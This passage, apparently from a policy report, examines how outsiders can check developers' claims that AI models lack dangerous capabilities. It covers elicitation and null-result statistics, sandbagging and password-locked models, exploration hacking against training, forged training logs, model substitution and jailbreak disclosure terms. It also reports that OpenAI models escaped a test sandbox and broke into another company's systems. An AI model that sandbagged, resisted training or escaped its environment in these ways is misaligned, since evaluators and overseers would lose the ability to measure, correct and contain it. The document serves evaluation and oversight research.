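Opus 5's results show that "we did not train the model to do this" is poor evidence that the model can't do it. They don't test data filtering, because leaving out deliberate cyber training is different from removing security material from the pretraining data. Roland and colleagues found that removing their cybersecurity module made a model worse at predicting security papers, but they didn't test whether it also became worse at hacking, so their results don't settle whether stricter filtering would help either. They warn that when a dangerous ability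 overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

Anthropic also tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. An outsider could judge how well this worked only by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the attempt. Opus 5, two models later, had strong cyber skills, and Anthropic relies on filters to keep most customers from using them.

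### The cost to legitimate research

A model that never learned about dangerous viruses will also be less useful to people who develop vaccines against them. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", and the strict filter removed any document the list flagged. General knowledge scores barely fell, but a general test contains few questions a virologist would ask. Before adopting such a filter, a developer should have specialists in neighbouring fields try the model on their own work.

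Mistakes in data filtering are also harder to correct than mistakes in a filter around the model. Anthropic rewrote the biology filter on Fable 5 within months. A developer that removes too much from the training data has to teach the missing material later or train a new model. If it removes too little, it may not find out until it has paid for the whole training run.

Removable modules and restricted databases would let vetted researchers keep access to the dangerous knowledge. But like any access scheme, they require identity checks and create a risk that users will resell their access. The developer also has to store the dangerous module or data somewhere. A developer that wants to make the strongest claim that its open-weight model lacks a capability may therefore have to offer researchers a separate closed model.

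### The strongest claim this approach supports

For factual knowledge, a developer could write:

> We removed documents on hazardous virology from Model X's training data, using a filter whose rules and error rates we publish. With every safeguard off and no reference material in the prompt, the version released on 4 January 2027 scores no more than 30 percent on the named test, where guessing scores 25 percent. After a skilled team fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, it still scores at least five points below an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

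A team that closed the gap with the same amount of data would refute this claim. A large developer is unlikely to train a second full-size model just for the comparison, but it could train a smaller pair and say that it is extrapolating. It should also state how much it would cost to collect the fine-tuning data from scratch. The claim covers only attackers who stay within the stated limits, and none of the published experiments supports the conclusion that a filtered model could never learn the subject.

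For a skill, the developer can truthfully describe what it left out of training, but that description says little about what the model can do. The inability claim has to rest on tests of the finished model:

> The version of Model X released on 4 January 2027 produces no full exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, even with every safeguard off and after a skilled team has spent four weeks and $100,000 on tools and fine-tuning.

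Opus 4.8, with its two full exploits, would already fail that standard.

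## Testing for a capability and reading a null result

To support a claim that a model cannot do something, a developer has to try hard to make the model succeed and report that it failed. This failure, called a null result, is weak evidence by itself, because a model that can do the task may still fail if it refuses or is given poor instructions. A good test rules out these other explanations one at a time.

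### The procedure

1. Test a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusals or filters. This rules out the possibility that the model could do the task but declined, or that something blocked its answer.
2. Give the model tools and a large budget, as an attacker would. This rules out a failure caused by a bare set-up. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers put better software around the same model, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.
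3. Try several elicitation methods, such as different prompts, worked examples and picking the best of many answers. This makes it less likely that the testers happened to choose the one method that doesn't suit the model.
4. Fine-tune the model on the task. Some abilities don't appear under any prompt the testers think of, and training can bring them out.
5. Have experts take the same test. The expert baselines on two of OpenAI's biology tests are about 20 percent and 80 percent, so a model that scored 50 on both would be far better than the experts on one and far worse on the other.
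6. Report the effort, including the hours, the money, the number of attempts and the methods that didn't work. Readers can then judge whether the testers gave up too early.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers try too little to draw out their models' abilities, and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this affects the results.

The second step also requires secure test computers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems.

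### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took most of these steps in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that tests of open-weight models cover the modifications an attacker could feasibly make. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger gpt-oss model by playing an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests almost to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology,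 with a web browser, and another in hacking, with 264 practice exercises.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model had scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused, and the retrained model beat the expert baseline. But the retrained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created extra training data for that skill. On OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

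Any improvement from the hacking training on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version of the model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on a stronger model's solutions and letting it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

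OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The evidence is unusually good, because readers know roughly what the testers spent and what they tried. It also has gaps, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. Their training data was limited, and the software around the model was simple. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which better software might partly correct. The conclusion also depends partly on the comparison with o3, so if OpenAI underestimated o3, it probably underestimated gpt-oss too.

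Wallace and colleagues also used the test to measure how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models people could already download, and found that it added little. They warn, however, that a series of releases that each add little could together reach a dangerous level.

### Why testers need more access than attackers

A testing team has a few weeks with a model, but after release far more people can attack it for years. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test is meaningful only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Extra access is the most practical way to give testers that advantage. If a skilled team that can retrain a model can't get it to do something, a person who can only type prompts probably can't either.

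Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. To test the idea, they used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each method. They added one model published by other researchers to these 64, then attacked all 65 with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity.

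On 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when compared with a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the study's co-authors outside the institute had not seen. A developer can therefore use the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve, but not as a guaranteed upper limit, because the secret attack recovered more on the other five models.

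When milder tampering (fine-tuning on harmless text or deleting some of the weights) brought back a lot of knowledge, prompt attacks tended to do so as well. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack modestly raised one measure of its accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.82.

All 65 models came from one fairly small model that had originally learned the material. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new material, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that prompting alone could have reached the same level. Such a score is a reason to investigate if the developer's claim covers only prompting, but it refutes the claim of a developer about to publish the weights, provided the training stayed within the limits the claim sets.

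### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The table shows what such rates would mean for an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts.

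| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still plausible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If every trial fails, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that an attacker with the same number of attempts has less than a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95 percent confident that the attacker's chance is below 5 percent, they need about 58 times as many trials as the attacker has attempts.

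Few tests are that large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A perfect result on that set leaves open a failure rate of 0.14 percent, or about one in 700. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. It also shows that testers who check after every trial whether they already have enough evidence need up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

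Test prompts are often less independent than their number suggests, because people write them from templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next version too. Kaur gives a standard correction for prompts that come in groups of *m* similar ones, where ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

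With 1,000 prompts in groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 294, which raises the upper bound from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

The developer also has to say what it counted, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response from Claude 2, an early model. It had collected five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers can't calculate from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. A claim about the product should give that share, because responses are what users receive.

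### Why an attacker is not a random draw

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's method assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable for estimating how often a known kind of request gets a harmful answer. But an attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts depend on earlier ones and their chance of success changes. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the success rate of the prompt an attacker eventually finds.

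Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that a limited number of samples can show how a model performs on average over a known range of tasks. The samples cannot show that it behaves correctly on every input in a huge set, because all its errors could lie in a small part that nobody tested. Suppose a model has a trillion possible inputs and a million of them unlock a dangerous ability. Thirty thousand random tests would miss all of them 97 percent of the time, and an attacker needs only one. The proof covers simplified models and testers who see only the outputs, so it does not rule out that testers could do better by examining or retraining the model.

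Kaur suggests counting whole campaigns as trials, rather than individual prompts. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different team starting from scratch. To know how much evidence a failed campaign provides, the developer needs a positive control, which means running the same campaign on a model known to have the capability.

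In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of models that have the capability and appears to succeed against 10 percent of those that don't. A failure is nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and three independent failures are 729 times as likely. If the campaign instead appeared to succeed against 85 percent of incapable models, perhaps because its graders accept plausible nonsense, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely (0.15 ÷ 0.1). The success rate against capable models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models they could use as controls, but almost none publish the results.

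### Models that hold back

A model may also fail because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. A dishonest developer could train it to sandbag, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Sandbagging could be a side effect of training, or a model could work out that a low score serves its goals. Researchers study the problem by training password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a certain password. Random testing would almost never find the password.

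Fine-tuning can usually recover a capability that a model is hiding. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about seven billion weights to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some behind a different password. But poor examples gave worse results, however many the researchers used. This matters for very capable models, because people can't write good examples for tasks that no person can do.

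*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and the other had to identify them. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team had classified only one correctly and had wrongly accused all three honest models. One of those was a small public model that the first team had padded with layers that did nothing. Reading transcripts failed because one sandbagging model had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes of internal activity flagged that model, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the first team had trained into other models.

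The team got two of the five right when it had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on one correct solution to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the contest. The same training also raised an honest model's score on one test by ten points, so an improvement wasn't proof of sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability claim, because the developer needs to know the model's real ability and can use the higher score whatever the cause.

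Training the models to stop refusing brought back none of the hidden ability, so completing the first step of the procedure doesn't let a developer skip the fourth. Training on a different task also failed for the model that held back on only one task. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has its own reasons to hold back.

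Three studies from 2026 found further weaknesses in methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrowed a method that psychologists use to catch people faking memory loss, based on the reasoning that someone who scores worse than chance must know the right answers to avoid them. Small models told to underperform did not score below chance, but favoured certain answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* examined those skewed positions as a warning sign, but a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that probe results vary between models and that a probe trained on one type of deception often misses another.

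A model might also resist some kinds of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's attempts earn a reward, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never attempts the right approach. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to resist in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The models kept their scores low during reinforcement learning and performed normally on other tasks. Fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities, and the researchers could detect the resistance by monitoring the models or adding random noise to their weights.

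Current leading models sometimes reasoned about holding back in this way when they had enough information about their training, but Jang and colleagues found them less likely to actually hold back. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss and tried worked examples only for hacking. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss was resisting, but a developer testing a more capable model should use both methods.

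*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that training a model on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning could restore its performance, even when the supervisor was weaker than the model. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, neither method was reliable alone, and the combination failed if the model could tell training from real use, because it could then perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The experiments also used short, single-step tasks, whereas a long project gives a model many more places to hide a deliberate mistake.

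### When tamper resistance gets in the auditor's way

Fine-tuning is therefore the best tool for both auditors and attackers to find hidden abilities. A developer who makes a model resist fine-tuning makes the auditor's job harder as well as the attacker's.

Suppose a developer trains a model to withhold its knowledge of hazardous biology unless the prompt contains a password, and also makes the model resistant to further training. The knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone with the password can use it, but an auditor who fine-tunes the model sees the score stay low and wrongly concludes that the knowledge is gone. An honest developer could create a similar problem by accident if its unlearning method only hides the knowledge and its defence against fine-tuning works. The auditor would then see the same low score until someone found another way to elicit the knowledge.

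Defences against fine-tuning have rarely been a practical problem for auditors so far, because auditors, like attackers, can still defeat most of them by changing their training settings. In Che and colleagues' tests, only TAR held up well, and just one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biology score by more than ten points. But the TAR models were poor at producing fluent text, so few developers would want to release one. Fine-tuning may continue to favour the attacker, since a defence has to survive every choice of data and settings. If researchers do develop such a defence for open-weight models, auditors will lose much of their ability to confirm that a capability is absent.

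A developer could reduce the conflict by giving auditors a copy of the model from before it added the tamper resistance. If fine-tuning can't bring out the capability in that copy either, the case for absence is much stronger. The developer can't do this when the same training both removes the knowledge and protects against relearning. It could instead run a positive control by applying the same defence to a model with a known password-locked skill and asking the auditors to recover the skill. If they can't, their failure on the real model is weak evidence of absence. If the developer filtered the training data, auditors can also inspect what went into it, which doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

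### Whether a test can ever set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, testers know only that their own methods didn't work, and they have no principled way to tell whether better ones exist. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5 to 100 percent came from new software around an unchanged model. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a task might also succeed after learning from material in its prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't fully solve this problem, because nobody can collect training examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

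Tests can still be useful, because a decision about releasing a model seldom requires proof. Kaur compares the problem to drug trials, which support claims in proportion to their size, and shows how to calculate the evidence a decision needs. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5 percent, which would be acceptable, and that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then approve the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1 to 100, which takes 915 trials without a failure. The same calculation requires 9,204 trials if the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. For rates around 1 in 100,000, Kaur concludes that no feasible set of fixed prompts is large enough and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

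Clymer and colleagues consider evidence of inability strong when a model falls far short of the dangerous level, and give GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A low score on the dangerous task doesn't establish that a model falls that far short, as GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent score showed. The developer should be able to report that the model still fails much easier tasks after fine-tuning and with good tools.

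The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the testers could outperform every relevant attacker, but they doubt that today's testers can. That doubt is less serious when amateurs attack a closed model, because the testers can retrain the model and the attackers can only prompt it. It is much more serious once the weights are public, because a well-funded state can then use every method the testers had. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to give testers the advantage when an AI system acts on its own, because the system might be better at using its abilities than any human is at drawing them out.

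## What outsiders can check

Outsiders can run few of these tests on a closed model without the developer's help. How much help they need depends on the claim.

| What the claim rests on | What an outsider needs to show it is false | Who has that today |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Records of what customers did and which accounts the developer closed | The developer, and a court if there is a lawsuit |
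| Trained refusal | Prompt access to the named version with its filters off | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise testers the developer invites |
| Filter | Prompt access to the service; the filter's verdicts and thresholds speed up the search | Any customer can send prompts; the UK AI Security Institute also saw the verdicts for GPT-5.6 |
| Unlearning | The weights, or permission to fine-tune the model | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise the developer and testers it invites |
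| Data filtering | The training data, the filter's rules and the training logs, plus the weights to test the result | Anyone, for research models such as those of O'Brien and colleagues; usually only the developer, for commercial ones |

An outsider can sometimes refute such a claim without access to the model's weights. For example, a customer could do so by getting a working exploit from a model that supposedly can't write one.

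### Open and closed training data

O'Brien and colleagues published the training data for their *Deep Ignorance* models, the code for the filter and the models themselves, including the unfiltered one. An outsider who doubts the filter can search the data for the name of a virus, change the filter's threshold and run it again, or fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models side by side. Repeating the whole filtering run would take about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The main restriction is that researchers have to apply to see the hazardous biology papers behind the keyword list.

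Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says it cleaned and filtered the data, using classifiers among other methods. Outsiders can't tell from this which subjects the classifiers removed, or how thoroughly. The owner of a virology website can see whether Anthropic's crawler visited, but not whether the pages ended up in the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the launch, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

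Competition is one reason for such secrecy, and safety is another. A published list of every document that a virology filter removed would save an attacker much of the work of collecting them, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that work to be the main obstacle to retraining. A developer could still publish the filter's rules and error rates and show the list to an inspector it trusts.

### Why the weights cannot show what a model learned from

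Even an inspector who has the weights can't prove from them that the developer never used a document. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, trace the problem to the way training works. Each step averages the corrections from a small batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here g₁ to g_b are the corrections for the *b* examples in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. Only the average correction affects the weights, so two examples with corrections of 2 and 6 have the same effect as two with corrections of 3 and 5, because both pairs average 4. Real corrections are long lists of numbers, so exact matches are much harder to find. But Thudi and colleagues proved that close matches exist under realistic assumptions, and found some in experiments with standard models and datasets.

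A developer that had trained on a forbidden document could forge its training log. It would replace each logged batch containing the document with one that didn't contain it but produced almost the same correction to the model's weights. An inspector who repeated the step would get the reported weights, apart from the small differences that hardware causes anyway. The developer could then claim, without changing the model at all, that it had unlearned the document. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only claim to have followed a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

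Their argument concerns whether a developer used certain data, not what the model can do. A tester can still check whether a model knows virology. Forging a log to hide a whole subject would probably also be much harder than forging one to hide a single document, because the developer would need harmless substitutes for a very large number of batches.

### What a proof of training data would add

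*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make false logs harder to produce. The developer gives a verifier its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. This prevents the forgery that Thudi and colleagues describe, because replacing one document would change the required order of the whole dataset.

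The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly produced it. For a piece of text *d*, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation of d = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so its accuracy on that text should peak at the next checkpoint. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the peak will be missing or weaker. Checking 1 percent of the data this way takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. The verifier can also repeat suspicious segments of the training, which requires more computing.

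The developer of a supposedly filtered model could cheat by training on extra data and not reporting it. The memorisation test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden text. Repeating the segment of training that included the hidden data reveals it. In an experiment with a version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues could detect extra text from a different source even when it made up only 5 percent of a segment. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments could escape notice. Their training run had 18 segments. If only one contained hidden data, a verifier who repeated two at random would have a one-in-nine chance of picking it, and would use about 11 percent of the original computing.

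This weakness matters for hazardous subjects, which take up little space in training data. Two passes over the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models amounted to 0.06 percent of the models' original training. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist until training is under way.

Commercial developers would probably object most to handing over their data, weights and code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the developer first provide only hashes of these, and that the two sides later run the checks on a computer cluster they both trust, so the verifier never sees the raw data. The cost of the checks would probably grow in proportion to the computing the developer uses.

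Cryptography offers stronger guarantees but requires much more computation. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a computation followed the declared steps without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training on the same hardware would take about 83 years. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims only to prove that a model was trained on a particular approved dataset, while keeping the dataset private. That could help a hospital show that it used the right records, but an inability claim also needs evidence that the developer didn't use anything else.

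### Whether the tested model is the one being served

A test result may not apply to the product even if everyone is honest. Anthropic's biology red-teamers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final model, though it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities.

Companies that resell access to models, or run open-weight models for customers, also have a financial reason to substitute something cheaper. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights.

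An outsider can look for a substitution by comparing behaviour. When people ask language models to pick a random number, letter or colour, each model has its own favourites. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these habits as a fingerprint. They put the same simple questions many times to a suspect service and to one they trust, then calculate a p-value for each question, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two services behaved identically. They combine the p-values with a standard formula:

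T = average of tan((0.5 − p) × π)

overall p ≈ 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

The formula gives extra weight to strong evidence from a single question. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and a fifth has 0.001, T is about 64 and the overall p-value is about 0.005, low enough to reject the claim that the services match. In tests on 16 models, 250 requests were usually enough to detect a complete substitution. Miao and colleagues estimated the cost of an audit for four models, and each estimate was less than five cents.

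The method needs a trusted service for comparison. The developer's own service can fill that role when the suspect is a reseller, but there is usually no independent reference for checking the developer itself. A laboratory that tested a closed model before launch could record its fingerprint and compare it with the public service later. A legitimate change to the service's standing instructions might cause a false alarm. The comparison might also miss a change in how the service handles dangerous requests, because all the test questions are harmless.

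Small changes to a model are also hard to detect from its text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of the same model with its weights rounded to eight bits. The classifiers did no better than chance, although in earlier work the same approach had distinguished different models with about 98 percent accuracy. Cai and colleagues also point out that a dishonest service could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

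Another way to cheat is to substitute the cheaper model in a small share of replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect this, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how likely that model would have been to write each reply. Outsiders can therefore use it to check open-weight models, but not closed ones.

Special hardware can tie a test to a product more directly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The developer loads its model into the enclave and the auditor loads the test, both in encrypted form, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the score and hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the service, another enclave checks that the model has the same hash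 and signs each reply.

The prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times. Customers would still have to trust the hardware maker. The design also lets a developer test a rounded model and serve the full one. This is risky for an unlearned model because rounding can change how much knowledge tests find in it. For a claim about a filtered service, the signed record would have to cover the filters as well as the weights.

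Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which model produced a reply, without anyone having to trust a hardware maker. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one pass of a 13-billion-weight model through a long text takes close to 15 minutes. But they list a vendor's report of 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-weight model, so these proofs may become practical much sooner than proofs of training.

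### When a limit is silent

A tester can know which model is being served without knowing whether the developer has limited its abilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately weakened the model's help with some AI development work, such as designing the systems that train large models, without telling affected users. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which listed methods such as modifying the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and doing a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

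An engineer who asked Fable 5 to design a training system and got a mediocre plan couldn't tell whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had made it worse. Anthropic also claimed that the model was well below its human engineers at AI research. Anyone who tested that claim through Fable 5 might have got poor results even if the claim was false, so poor results would have been almost worthless as evidence. Outsiders had to rely on testers that Anthropic had invited, such as METR, whose findings were consistent with the claim.

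Users learned about the limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said that Anthropic had underhandedly undermined his access to leading models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed course the next day and quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

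Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. Its apps now visibly send flagged requests to an Opus model, as they already did with cybersecurity requests. Programs that connect to Fable 5 directly receive a reason when the system blocks a request. Willison's follow-up, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), includes the company's explanation for the original secrecy: people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust enough takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, catching fewer harmless requests by mistake, and release the model sooner.

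Attackers learn something about the filter from each visible block. But a hidden limit also misleads honest testers, and a developer that uses one can't cite the public's failed attempts as evidence that the model lacks a skill. To find an undisclosed limit, an outsider would ideally compare the public service with an unrestricted copy of the same model. If the model is closed, only the developer can supply that copy.

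### Who tests models now

Government institutes often get the most access. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before its release, with inside information about the filters, and the US government has tested a filter on Fable 5. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and uses the evaluators' findings when it decides whether to release a model. For Mythos 5, these evaluators included a team from the consulting firm Deloitte, which tested the model with specialists in biological defence.

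These arrangements give testers access that the public can't get, but the developer usually decides whom to invite, which version to provide and how long they can test it. Private testers may also depend on the developer for future work. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for developers, including OpenAI, and released models for governments, including the EU's AI Office. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are. He also says that developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

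Developers also pay bounties to people who find jailbreaks. These programmes reach many more testers than an institute could employ, but participants may have to accept strict terms. Independent researchers and reporters can avoid those terms by testing models as ordinary customers, but they then get no extra access.

### Secrecy and legal risk for researchers

A claim is hard to refute in public if the people who find counterexamples can't publish them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it gives express consent. OpenAI's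 covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

Researchers who test safeguards outside the bounties may be breaking developers' usage policies, which forbid attempts to obtain harmful outputs. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. But AI developers often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes, so the promise may not apply, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of contract.

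Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, since criminals could use it. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also suggest that companies may have less creditable motives for secrecy, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding a written record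 that could help someone sue them. Both find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but the terms they quote are the companies' own.

They accept that researchers should keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already allows much of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and alert other companies. The programme, which is unpaid, doesn't cover biology, so outsiders can more easily challenge Anthropic publicly on its cyber filters than on its biological ones.

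### Tests that only some people may lawfully run

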